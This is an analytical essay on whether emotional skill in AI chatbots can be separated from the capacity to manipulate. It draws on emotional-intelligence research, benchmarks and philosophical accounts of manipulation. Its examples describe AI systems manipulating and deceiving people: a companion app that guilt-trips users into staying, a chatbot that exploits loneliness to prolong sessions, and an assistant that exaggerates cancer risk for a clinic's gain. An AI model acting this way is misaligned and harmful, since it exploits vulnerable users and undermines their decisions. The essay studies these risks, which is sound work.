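# Whether emotional intelligence in AI can be separated from the capacity to manipulate

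## What emotional intelligence means in a machine, and what separating it would mean

Emotional intelligence is the ability to perceive, understand and respond effectively to feelings. Psychologists coined the term for people, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* cites surveys in which almost one in four American adults and 13% of adolescents had turned to AI for emotional support or mental health advice. A chatbot that reads feelings well can comfort these users, but it may also be able to exploit them. Researchers disagree about whether developers can remove the capacity to exploit while keeping the ability to comfort.

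Suppose a man writes to a chatbot late most evenings. He talks about work and television, and mentions in passing that he has not seen his friend Sam since the spring. The chatbot correctly infers that he is lonely. It can use that inference to suggest that he ring Sam tomorrow, and help him think of what to say. It can also use it to keep him typing, by asking one more question, reminding him that it is always available, or hinting that Sam might not understand him so well. Both uses are plausible, and both rely on the same inference. ElliQ, a companion robot for lonely people, prompts its users to contact their loved ones. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (Parks, Atluru and colleagues, 2025), a paper funded by the company Inflection AI, gives the example of a chatbot that encourages sad users to lean on it instead of building relationships.

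### Ability and trait

*Emotional Intelligence* (Salovey and Mayer, 1990) proposed the concept as a set of skills for monitoring one's own and other people's feelings, telling them apart, and using the information to guide thought and action. *The Ability Model of Emotional Intelligence* (Mayer, Caruso and Salovey, 2016) sets out a later version of the theory with four branches: perceiving emotions, using them to help thinking, understanding them, and managing them in oneself and others. The most advanced skill on the managing branch is handling other people's emotions "to achieve a desired outcome". The theory does not specify who desires the outcome or whether it has to be good for the person whose emotions are being managed. Salovey and Mayer had already warned in 1990 that people with these skills could use them for antisocial ends.

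Some writers define emotional intelligence as serving good ends. Parks and colleagues, for example, regard a person who exploits others' feelings as less emotionally intelligent for doing so. Such a definition assumes an answer to whether emotional intelligence can be separated from manipulation. The neutral sense is more useful because it leaves open whether the same skill can lead to both the phone call to Sam and the extra hour of chat.

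A rival school treats emotional intelligence as a set of beliefs that people hold about their own emotional lives, measured by questionnaire, rather than as an ability. Petrides and Mavroveli (2018) take this view in *Theory and Applications of Trait Emotional Intelligence*, and their fifteen facets include self-esteem and general happiness as well as the perception of feelings. Little of this applies to a chatbot, but their objection to ability tests applies rather well. They argue that emotional experience is subjective, so a test of it has no true answer key. They add that a high score may reflect a large vocabulary or theoretical knowledge of emotion, and a language model has plenty of both.

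### Empathy and warmth

Salovey and Mayer defined empathy as both comprehending another person's feelings and re-experiencing them. Most researchers now separate the two. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) uses the common terms "cognitive empathy" for understanding what someone else thinks and feels, and "affective empathy" for sharing the feeling. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Mark Davis and colleagues include compassion as a further component, which is concern for the other person and a wish to relieve their suffering.

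A model can have cognitive empathy without affective empathy because understanding a feeling, in this sense, only requires correctly inferring what someone feels, and why, from a description of their situation. A person who has never had toothache can still predict that a patient in the dentist's chair will wince, and a program that has learned the relevant regularities can make the same kind of inference. Affective empathy would require the observer to share some of the patient's pain. Models have no body or evolved nervous system, and no accepted test shows whether they feel anything. Parks and colleagues therefore set aside the question of feeling and use the term "functional emotional intelligence" for sensing emotional cues, explaining them, responding suitably and adapting over time.

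Williams and Rosman tried to measure both kinds of empathy. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 0.80 on a test of judging what a person in a given situation most likely feels, compared with 0.71 for a group of psychology students. On a questionnaire about sharing other people's feelings, it scored 14, while undergraduates averaged about 44. The questionnaire result is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents describe themselves and developers train chatbots in how to do that. The low score may reflect only this training rather than the presence or absence of an inner life.

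Warmth is a manner of speaking that leads people to infer friendly intent, and it is distinct from both kinds of empathy. It requires no skill at reading feelings, since a greetings card can be warm, and it doesn't prove a motive. The studies reviewed in *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) show how much depends on the reader's inference. People rate AI-generated language as more empathic than human language, but they rate a text as less empathic when they think an AI produced it. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares people and models in emotional-support conversations, found that some models scored higher than the average person on perceived empathy, and attributed this to stylistic warmth and fluency. The humans used a wider range of strategies and made more inferences from context, so a high empathy rating may reflect the manner of a response more than skill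 at reading feelings.

### How well models read feelings

Models already outscore people on standard tests of emotional intelligence. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models, tested around the end of 2024, averaged 81% on five such tests, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies. In a typical item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. But these tests describe the situation clearly and list the possible answers. The items of at least three of the tests are also online, so they may have been in the models' training data.

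*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) tested nine models, most of them from 2025, on harder material, with less flattering results. Its 480 items were in English and Chinese. Some had right answers, such as naming an emotion or judging how serious a crisis was. Others called for open-ended dialogue, which the researchers scored by comparing replies in pairs and converting the wins into Elo ratings, as used in chess. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the second-best accuracy in both languages, but in dialogue it came eighth in English and last in Chinese. The Chinese model Kimi-k2 was only 47% accurate in English and 52% in Chinese, yet in dialogue it came first in English and second in Chinese. When their English replies were compared directly, GPT-5 beat Kimi-k2 in 1.4% of the comparisons that did not end in a draw.

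One of the Chinese test cases suggests what influenced the ratings. A woman has prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. ByteDance's Doubao put her unspoken hurt into words, saying that he can remember a colleague's occasion but forgets hers. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and moved on to a list of communication techniques. Doubao's reply understandably won, but a preference between replies doesn't show which would have helped her more a week later. Manner also explains part of GPT-5's low rank. The dialogues measured five things, and in English GPT-5 ranked last for natural expression but second for emotion regulation.

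All nine models had trouble with feelings that people hide, and none scored above 38.33% on these in English. In one example, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models answered "hurt" when the correct answer was "dislike". Models would likely also have trouble recognizing that a man is lonely if he never uses the word "lonely".

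*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, among them Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 200 real conversations. Eleven participants had tagged their own emotions from a list of twenty as they talked to a chatbot, and the models had to guess the tags. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed emotions and false guesses. Ten of the eleven models scored between 0.133 and 0.141. The measure is strict, since "nervous" counts as wrong where the participant chose "jittery", but even with partial credit for near misses the best model reached only 0.278. The project's summary, *How Well Do LLMs Understand Emotions?*, adds that models read participants with diagnoses such as anxiety or depression less accurately than the others. That finding is tentative with so few participants, but it is worrying if it holds up, because a misreading could hurt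 these users badly.

The models ranked differently depending on the skill tested. Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which of two replies a participant would prefer, with 65% correct compared with 50% for guessing, but the worst at answering yes-or-no questions about the replies from the participant's point of view. Lubrano and colleagues conclude, as Lv and colleagues do, that emotional intelligence in a model is a set of skills that vary largely independently.

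These studies are evidence against treating emotional intelligence as indivisible, but they are much weaker evidence that manipulation can be separated from it. They separated recognising a feeling from talking well about it. Neither study compared talking well to help the lonely man with talking well to hold on to him, which is the comparison that matters here.

### Where the skill comes from

Language models learn about emotion through training rather than from rules written by developers. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next word across an enormous quantity of human writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors. The writing includes letters of condolence, family quarrels, novels and advice columns, as well as sales pitches and scammers' messages. Predicting what a jilted character will do next is easier with some internal record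 of what the character feels, so training favours such records.

The psychologist Mark Thornton, in work reported by the Association for Psychological Science, compares a chatbot's consoling replies to the wisdom of crowds. At a livestock fair in 1906, the statistician Francis Galton found that the average of hundreds of guesses at an animal's weight was very close to the true weight, because individual errors cancelled out. On this view, a chatbot's reply to bad news is a kind of average of very many human attempts at consolation, with the clumsiest parts removed. Thornton calls the mechanism mundane, and it requires no feeling.

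After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples that show how an assistant should answer. They then collect judgments of which of two replies is better and train the model to produce more of the preferred kind, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lv and colleagues suspect that this stage produces formulaic sympathy, stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel" that are rewarded in training but leave users unmoved. They compared finished models and did not vary the training, so this remains a hypothesis. Kimi-k2's profile does fit the broader idea that later training shapes how a model converses more than size or general intelligence does. Roughly, pretraining gives a model most of its abilities, while fine-tuning and feedback determine much of how it ordinarily behaves and sounds.

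### Four things one might separate

Two people who disagree about whether emotional intelligence can be separated from manipulation can both be right if they mean different kinds of separation.

The most demanding kind of separation concerns capability, which is what a model can do if someone asks, prompts or retrains it to. A model separated at this level could work out that the man is lonely and help him ring Sam, but no instruction or further training could make it use his loneliness against him. People who argue that separation is impossible claim that no such model can be built, or at least that it would lose its ability to help.

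Disposition is what a model tends to do in ordinary use. A model that could do either thing with the man's loneliness might still suggest the phone call in conversation after conversation. Psychologists make the same distinction for people, using ability tests to measure how someone can behave and trait questionnaires to measure how they usually behave. *Self-Reported Levels of Personality Functioning from the Operationalized Psychodynamic Diagnosis (OPD) System* reports that the two typically correlate at only 0.20 to 0.40. Mayer and colleagues similarly report a correlation of 0.25 between emotional intelligence and agreeableness.

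A developer could also change only how the chatbot speaks. A flat, businesslike chatbot can still detect that the man is lonely, and a well-placed question may keep him up as effectively as an endearment would. A very warm one can wish him good night and tell him to ring Sam. Finally, a supplier could leave the model unchanged and restrict who may use it and for what. It might license the model to a charity that befriends isolated people and refuse it to an app that earns money by the minute. This sort of control is weakest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

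Suppose a developer trains a model until it recommends the friend in ninety-nine out of a hundred such conversations. Separation has then succeeded at the level of disposition. A company builds an app on the model and instructs it to make sessions as long as possible. The model complies, using the same reading of the lonely man, which shows that separation has failed at the level of capability. If the developer finds out and cuts the company off, the restriction on use has worked, although the model can still do everything it could do before.

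A model that lacks the capability to exploit loneliness will also lack the disposition, but good behaviour in ordinary use proves little about what a model would do after a hostile instruction or a week of retraining. Evidence for one level is therefore often poor evidence for another. A large sample of everyday conversations can establish a disposition, but testing whether the capability is gone requires determined attempts to bring out the bad behaviour. At every level, someone also has to distinguish keeping a person company from exploiting them, which can be hard because a long chat may sometimes be what the person wants and may do them good.

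## What makes emotional influence manipulative

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers someone reasons to weigh, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Most emotional influence is neither, but not all of it is manipulation, and there is no agreed test for telling which is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), last revised in March 2026, surveys the main proposals. Four ordinary cases show how these proposals differ.

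A hospital patient is too frightened to follow the surgeon's explanation of an operation. A nurse sits with him, speaks slowly and waits until he can think, and then he makes his own decision. A fundraiser shows passers-by a true and moving photograph of a child in a flooded village. A companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend or partner, tells a user who is about to log off that it will be sad if she leaves. A climber is set on a dangerous solo route. His friend, having run out of arguments, talks him out of it with insincere flattery, saying that the club's beginners would be lost without him on Saturday.

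### Getting round reason

The common view that manipulation bypasses reason counts either too few or too many cases as manipulation, depending on what "bypasses" means. If it means that the victim acts without deliberating at all, as people imagine happens with hypnosis and subliminal advertising, then nobody in the four cases is a manipulator, because even the app's user thinks about whether to go. If it covers any influence other than a reason, then all four are manipulators, including the nurse, because a slow voice is not an argument for or against surgery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that graphic warnings about texting while driving would also count, as would dressing up for a date.

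The looser standard wrongly treats emotion as separate from reasoning. Farina argues in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that emotion is part of how people deliberate. On one view that Farina discusses, a moral judgment is an emotion, and the reasons come afterwards as justification. On a milder view, emotions make people's values more salient to them. Either way, someone who can steer another person's emotions can steer their decisions, which is why machines that recognise emotion trouble Farina. But the same argument supports the nurse, because terror was impairing the patient's decision and calming him helped him make a better one. Farina accepts that software could do something similar for people who cannot control the intensity of an emotion and would want the help.

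Several philosophers therefore ask whether an influence makes deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. On this definition, the friend is manipulative but the nurse is not. The climber has an excellent reason to stay off the route, since it might kill him, but he stays off it out of vanity. It is hard to say which reasons count. A user enjoying a conversation at one in the morning has a reason to continue, but she also has a reason to stop if she has work at eight. A developer who wants a chatbot to respect her reasons has to decide whether it should go by what she wants now or by what she would endorse in the morning.

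### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short when it is false, and an emotion when it does not suit the situation. A person's attention can also go wrong, when they focus on something that matters little to the choice. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs and makes him feel unwarranted jealousy.

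Noggle's proposal suits emotional influence well because it allows for warranted and unwarranted feelings. If the patient's terror is out of proportion to the risk, the nurse who soothes him is bringing it closer to what the situation warrants. If the operation is very dangerous and she uses the same voice to make him feel safe, she is tricking him. The photograph is fair if the child is typical of the people the charity helps, since pity is then the right response. The app's message is unfair because nobody has shown that such a program can be sad, so it encourages a belief without good grounds and guilt that the user has no reason to feel.

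Noggle meant the norms as the influencer sees them, so a sincere fanatic who spreads his own groundless panic is not manipulating anyone. Others, including Jason Hanna, think the belief or feeling must actually be faulty. The disagreement matters more for software than for people because it is unclear whether an app regards anything as faulty. Only the factual standard therefore gives a definite answer for software.

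Some forms of manipulation, such as nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, can work without deceiving anyone. The app's user may know that the program feels nothing and still find it unpleasant to close the window on a pleading message. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing on medical consent, described a doctor who makes it clear that a refusal to take a drug will be upsetting. The patient takes the drug without being convinced. Manipulation of this kind makes refusal unpleasant, but not unpleasant enough to count as coercion. The flattering friend manipulates without applying such pressure, so pressure cannot explain every case either. Most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation.

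In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. An obvious objection is that this doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle answers in a 2025 book that both induce mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgment, as when a user keeps chatting though she knows she should be asleep. Shlomo Cohen thinks manipulation has no strict definition, only clear examples that other cases resemble to varying degrees. He and Noggle debate the question in a special issue of the Journal of Practical Ethics. The outcome matters little for judging chatbots, and a definition close to Rudinow's is enough: manipulation is influence that works by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting a weakness instead of by reasons the person could accept.

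### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation more simply, as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. People who find out afterwards feel played, because they did not understand their own motives at the time. For Susser and colleagues, the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's capacity to decide for themselves how to live.

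On this account, skill at reading feelings is dangerous because it helps a manipulator find the vulnerabilities to exploit. Susser and colleagues cite an Australian newspaper's 2017 report on internal Facebook documents, which said the company could tell when teenagers felt anxious, stupid or useless. Facebook said it had never used the information to target advertisements at them, but did not deny that it could.

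The patient may well not notice what the nurse is doing, so if secrecy were enough for manipulation, she would count as a manipulator. Susser and colleagues avoid this result by also asking whether the influence exploits a weakness or tries to correct it, a question they apply to "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice. The nurse is correcting a weakness. The app is a harder case for them because users can see its sentence. They suspect that an overt guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a covert one, and they argue that people who see through an influence can take it into account when they decide what to do.

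In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden. In one example, Zaire, an expert in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and who profits from it, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk argues that if seeing through an influence stops it from being manipulation, then whether a marketer has manipulated Zaire depends on how alert she is. The natural remedy would also be to educate the public, which is politically easier than restraining companies. The objection seems right for companion apps. A banner saying that the character is designed to keep people chatting would remove the secrecy, but a lonely user might stay just as long.

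The appeal to autonomy is also open to question. Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. They say that experiments should determine whether manipulative technology actually reduces autonomy.

### Not caring about reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone manipulates another person if they aim to get that person to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregard whether the method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. A typical manipulator would have used the method even if it revealed none.

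On Klenk's account, whether influence is manipulative depends on why the influencer chose the method. One fundraiser may pick the photograph because it shows what a flood does to a village, and so why the money is needed. Another may pick it because it raised the most money on a trial weekend, and would have used a picture unrelated to the flood if that had raised more. Klenk's account implies that the second fundraiser is manipulating people, although passers-by see the same photograph. The nurse would be manipulating her patient if all she wanted was a signature on the consent form. Klenk argues that notifications from the meditation app Headspace are manipulative if they are meant to increase engagement no matter what, but not if they are meant to show users that they have reason to meditate.

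An obvious objection is that this view counts most salespeople as manipulators, along with parents who get a toddler into a coat by making it a game. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation is not wrong by definition. The reply is consistent, but it means that calling an app manipulative is no longer a criticism, and that deciding which manipulation is wrong requires a separate theory.

The accounts give the following verdicts on the four cases.

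| What makes influence manipulative | Nurse | Fundraiser | Companion app | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It makes deliberation worse | No | Only if the picture crowds out relevant facts | Yes | Yes |
| It tricks someone into a faulty belief or feeling | Only if she makes him calmer than the risk warrants | Only if the child is untypical | Yes | Yes |
| It puts a price on refusal | No | No | Yes | No |
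| It is hidden and exploits a weakness | No | No, since its purpose is obvious | Only if the user does not see through it | Yes |
| It is careless about revealing reasons | Only if she just wants a signature | Only if takings alone decided the choice | Yes, if its makers chose the line to keep users | Yes |

The friend is a manipulator on four of the five accounts, yet few people would blame him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a man manipulates a woman into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. Plausibly, he did the right thing on balance, though an honest method would have been better if he could have found one. Both targets are better off, so harm to the target cannot be all that is wrong with manipulation. Claudia Mills thinks the problem is the manipulator's attitude to reasons, which are useful to him as "causal levers" whether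 or not they are good ones. The climber might be grateful to be alive and still resent being manipulated. A user might feel the same about a chatbot that lied to talk them out of danger.

### Whether a program can manipulate without intending to

Most of these definitions mention an aim or an intention, and it is not obvious that software has either. Suppose the companion app tries a thousand ways of saying good night and keeps the ones that users answer. It may keep "I'll be sad if you go" only because users answer it. No engineer wrote the line or wanted anyone to feel guilty, and the program need not have had any intention. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) addresses such cases, where a system may manipulate people without its designers' intent.

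If manipulation requires intention, the app only does something that closely resembles it. The philosophers Pepp and colleagues allow that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* argues for a concept of manipulation that doesn't require intention. In its example, an algorithm can produce an output because of how a man called Daniel is likely to react, and on this view the algorithm itself is then the manipulator. Daniel may also react strongly to a person he sees, but his likely reaction doesn't explain why that person looks the way they do. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* presents a later version of Klenk's account along similar lines, in which a function can take the place of an aim. An influence is not accidental if its function explains why it occurs.

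The concept of manipulation that does not require intention seems the better choice. A person who picked the same farewell because it kept lonely people online would be manipulating them, and the effect on the user is the same when an automatic procedure picks it. The company is still responsible, because someone chose to reward replies to the farewell, and a designer who gives too little thought to what such a reward will produce is careless in much the sense that Klenk describes.

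Klenk doubted whether machines could influence people in any other way, because most of them could not grasp causality, let alone what a reason is. That argument is dated, since a current chatbot can explain very well why someone with an exam in the morning should go to bed. It is still uncertain whether reasons affect which reply the chatbot gives, but researchers can test this by changing the facts. If the chatbot urges its user to keep chatting whether or not she has an exam, her reasons evidently do not determine its reply.

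### A list of techniques

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, defines rational persuasion and manipulation in terms of a model's output. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change what people believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to undermine a person's decision-making. Neither definition requires anyone to intend the result. The 2023 text of the European Union's AI Act, which the paper quotes, likewise covered manipulative techniques with "the objective to or the effect of" distorting behaviour where significant harm was likely.

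El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between harm from the outcome of persuasion and harm from the process itself. Advice to count calories may help one user and injure another who is already underweight, so a developer cannot easily judge it by its outcome. Manipulation harms a person's autonomy to some degree whatever the outcome, so they direct their proposals at the process. They sort the psychological mechanisms involved into six groups and list the model features that contribute to each.

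A chatbot can build trust and rapport through politeness, flattery and agreement. Users are more likely to anthropomorphise it, or attribute human traits to it, when it simulates emotion or calls itself "I". It can personalise messages using what it remembers or infers about the user. It can also deceive, for example by falsely claiming expertise, or use openly manipulative strategies such as gaslighting, threats and fearmongering. It can change how a choice looks by, for example, cherry-picking facts or adding a decoy option.

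Some of these mechanisms are more suspect than others. El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in personalisation, since someone with a history of burnout should hear the reasons for taking a break that apply to them. Personalisation becomes dangerous when combined with other mechanisms, because fearmongering works better when the system can use information about a person's anxiety. Rapport carries some risk even on its own, because people are more receptive to anyone they trust, whether the arguments are good or bad. El-Sayed and colleagues also hold that an AI system has none of the feelings its friendliness implies.

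The companion app's farewell fits the list closely because it simulates a feeling, and the paper gives expressions of emotional dependence on the user as an example of a way to build rapport. The friend's flattery is on the list too. But the nurse also builds trust, and the photograph stirs up distress, so a listed feature does not prove manipulation. Someone must still judge whether the influence undermines the person's decision. The paper acknowledges that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and mentions a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise while shaming the client's body.

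### What a developer could train against

If manipulation consists of identifiable techniques, a developer knows what to remove. They can, for example, write a rule that the assistant must never claim to be hurt when a user leaves, check transcripts against it, and train a second model to flag violations. El-Sayed and colleagues propose classifiers of this kind. The assistant can follow the rule without becoming worse at noticing that the user is lonely. Separating emotional intelligence from at least some forms of manipulation then looks like an ordinary, though difficult, engineering problem.

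If manipulation lies in the aim, or in a lack of care for reasons, no list of forbidden sentences will capture it. A chatbot might ask the lonely man in the same words whether he has rung Sam yet because the friendship would do him good, or because questions about Sam reliably keep him typing. To tell the difference, a developer would need to know what training rewarded and how the replies change when the man's interests change. If Klenk's account is right, developers also probably can't remove the capability to manipulate altogether, since any system that can affect feelings can presumably do so without regard to reasons, but the system's disposition to do so could still change.

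A filter is worth having even if Klenk is right, because it would stop the pleading farewell, which is manipulative on nearly every account. But if the company adds the filter and still rewards the model for long sessions, training would favour whatever permitted sentences keep people talking, which could include a well-timed question about Sam.

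## The argument that helping and manipulating use the same skill

According to the inseparability argument, developers cannot remove a model's capacity to manipulate without also removing its emotional intelligence, because comforting people and exploiting them both depend on predicting how they will react. The argument concerns only this capacity, so it could be true even though filters and better rewards change what a chatbot tends to do.

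### The premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Good emotional support requires accurate predictions of how a person will react to a message.
2. Manipulating a person's feelings requires the same predictions.
3. A supporter and a manipulator differ only in their goals.
4. Whoever controls a model can easily give it a different goal.
5. Therefore, developers who give a model the capacity to support people well cannot withhold the capacity to manipulate from bad actors who control it.

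This wording is a reconstruction, since the people who come closest to the argument state only parts of it. One of them is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation* quotes his prediction that AI systems will be emotionally smarter than people and so "better at emotionally manipulating people". Hinton thinks that models learned the skill from the web documents in their training data, where people often manipulate each other. In earlier remarks, reported in The News International's *AI would learn to manipulate humans, warns Godfather of AI*, he expected a much smarter AI to be good at manipulation because it would have learned it from humans.

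Hinton does not say that the two abilities are inseparable. Fortune (2025) reports that his remedy is to make AI more sympathetic toward people, which would give a model a better goal without changing its skill. This is reasonable to try, but if a model's goals can be replaced, as the argument assumes, someone else may be able to change the goal back.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for building AI systems that cooperate with each other and with people, comes closer to the whole argument. It says that cooperation often depends on understanding the other party, and that coercion does too, because knowing a target's weaknesses helps. An agent that learns to send messages others will believe can also use that ability to deceive them. The paper is about social skill in general rather than chatbots, and it leaves open whether researchers can improve cooperation without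 also improving coercion and deception. It asks which capabilities might help cooperation more than coercion, and suggests reputation systems, trusted mediators and contracts that bind several parties. These are all ways of communicating or making commitments, and the paper doesn't name a way of understanding people that would be useful only to those who mean well.

Psychologists call this kind of understanding "theory of mind". Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, defines it as the ability to attribute mental states to others and predict their behaviour. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, finds that using it to help a chatbot show empathy or adapt to the person it is talking to could bring risks as well as opportunities. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) accepts that theory of mind enables both beneficial and harmful capabilities.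 It recommends putting more effort into the skills that reliably benefit society rather than trying to remove theory of mind.

None of these writers supplies the premise that goals are easy to replace, but some evidence supports it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) turned general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 into political persuaders just by instructing them. With different instructions, Claude raised money for Save the Children. But these goals are legitimate, and a model that accepts them may still refuse to frighten a patient for profit. Testing how well such refusals survive a determined attempt to remove them requires experiments on training.

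The argument depends mostly on the premise that only the goal differs. Two activities can require the same skill without that skill being enough for both. Surgeons and pickpockets both need steady hands, but most surgeons could not take a wallet unnoticed. An ambulance driver, however, could drive a getaway car without learning a new skill. The argument succeeds only if the skill needed for emotional support is likewise enough for manipulation.

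### Three messages about a screening

An invented example shows how the argument is supposed to work. A patient is overdue for a cancer screening and afraid of what it might find. An assistant can send her one of three messages. The first gives the facts about the test and the appointment. The second also acknowledges that many people dread the result and offers to talk it through. The third exaggerates the danger of waiting. The assistant correctly predicts that she has a 40% chance of attending after the factual message, 60% after the kind one and 75% after the exaggerated one.

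Suppose attending is worth 10 points to her, and the exaggerated message does her 6 points of harm through distress and false belief, whether or not she attends. The exaggerated message is then worth 0.75 × 10 − 6 = 1.5 points to her. The clinic receives 10 points for each visit and does not share her distress.

| Message | Chance that she attends | Expected value to the patient | Expected income to the clinic |
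|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 40% | 4 | 4 |
| Acknowledges her fear | 60% | 6 | 6 |
| Exaggerates the danger | 75% | 1.5 | 7.5 |

An assistant working for the patient sends the kind message and one working for the clinic sends the exaggerated message, but both use the same three predictions. An assistant could also serve both parties by choosing the message with the highest total of the patient's value plus *w* times the clinic's income. It would then exaggerate when 1.5 + 7.5*w* exceeds 6 + 6*w*, that is, when *w* is greater than 3. With these numbers, a modest commercial interest does no harm, but a large one does, even if the assistant still gives the patient some weight.

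Suppose a developer tries to prevent this by making the assistant worse at predicting reactions, so that it predicts the average attendance, about 58%, after every message. The clinic's assistant no longer has a reason to exaggerate, because it estimates that every message brings in 5.8 points. But the patient's assistant no longer has a reason to be kind, because it estimates that the plain and kind messages are both worth 5.8 points to her. It still avoids exaggerating, because it still subtracts 6 points for exaggeration.

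This is a loss for the patient, but it may be worth accepting. If each assistant picks at random among the messages that look best to it, a patient with a loyal assistant gets 5 points on average instead of 6, and a patient who hears from the clinic's assistant gets about 3.8 instead of 1.5. Patients as a group would therefore gain from the duller assistant if more than 30% of them were dealing with the clinic's version. Under the inseparability argument, the two effects come together, but which is larger depends on who is using the models.

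*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives a reason to expect skill to be beneficial overall. When everyone becomes better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, just as two chess players who both train stay evenly matched, whereas gains in cooperation add up. This argument seems weaker for the clinic's assistant, which gets better at predicting the patient while she gets no better at resisting it, unless she has a capable assistant of her own.

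Removing only the more sensitive predictions, such as how distressed the patient will be, would backfire. The clinic's assistant never used the prediction of distress, so its behavior would not change. The patient's assistant would underestimate the harm of the exaggerated message. If it overlooked that harm entirely, it would value the three messages at 4, 6 and 7.5, and would exaggerate while trying to help her. In this example, a helper has to predict everything a manipulator predicts, and more.

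A rule against false statements would work better. It would exclude the exaggerated message without affecting any prediction, and both assistants would then choose the kind message. But the rule restricts only how the assistant uses its skill, so a clinic that could lift the rule would get the exaggerated message back. The rule would also allow a true message chosen to terrify.

### Whether prediction is already manipulation

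Some people defend a stronger claim, that anyone who can reliably predict your reactions cannot avoid manipulating you, so a skilled assistant could never be honest. The screening assistant predicts the effect of each message, so on this view even sending the plain one means choosing a 40% chance that the patient attends. Similarly, an assistant that presents its findings as slides instead of plain text is manipulating its audience if it predicts that they will react differently to slides.

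The reply is that a person can foresee an effect without exploiting a weakness. A doctor who tells a patient that his tumour is malignant knows the news will distress him, but she tells him because it is true and he has decisions to make. She doesn't deceive or pressure him, or use his distress to get something from him. If foreseeing his distress were enough to make her a manipulator, a doctor could avoid the charge by not thinking about how the patient would feel.

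The stronger claim is right that a good predictor has fewer excuses. A clerk who sends out plain letters may not know that a kinder one would bring in another twenty patients in every hundred, but the assistant does. There may also be no neutral wording. "Nine in ten patients survive" and "one in ten patients die" are equally accurate, and an assistant may know that this patient will accept treatment after reading one and refuse it after reading the other. It can give her both. If it has room for only one, it should choose the wording that helps her understand her situation, not the one that fills an appointment. The dispute then comes back to the assistant's goal, because what matters is how it chooses among the effects it foresees.

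*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) reaches a similarly strong conclusion for a different reason. It suggests that chatbots may be manipulative "by their very nature", because companies profit from keeping users engaged and so build chatbots that create a rapport that is false, since there is no human on the other side. This is an objection to warmth and to a business model, so it would largely not apply to a chatbot with a flat manner sold for a fixed fee, even if that chatbot could predict people's reactions very well. The objection may be justified, but it gives little support to the claim that helping and manipulating use the same skill.

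### Whether an exploiter counts as emotionally intelligent

Reserving the term "emotional intelligence" for good uses of the skill, as Parks and colleagues do, is one way to resist the argument, but the exploiter still has the ability under any name. Parks and colleagues also write that the exploiter and the helper use "the same ability".

A proposed index of emotional intelligence could report separate scores for, among other things, how accurately a system perceives emotions and how prosocial it is. The clinic's assistant could score the same as the patient's assistant on perception but badly on prosocial orientation. Its total score would be lower, but it would still have the information that exaggeration brings in 75% of patients.

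Their definition is still useful for deciding which products to approve. They want any unsafe response to count as an automatic failure, and a hospital choosing an assistant would be wise to use such a test. The definition is misleading only if someone infers from a high score that the product could not be used against patients.

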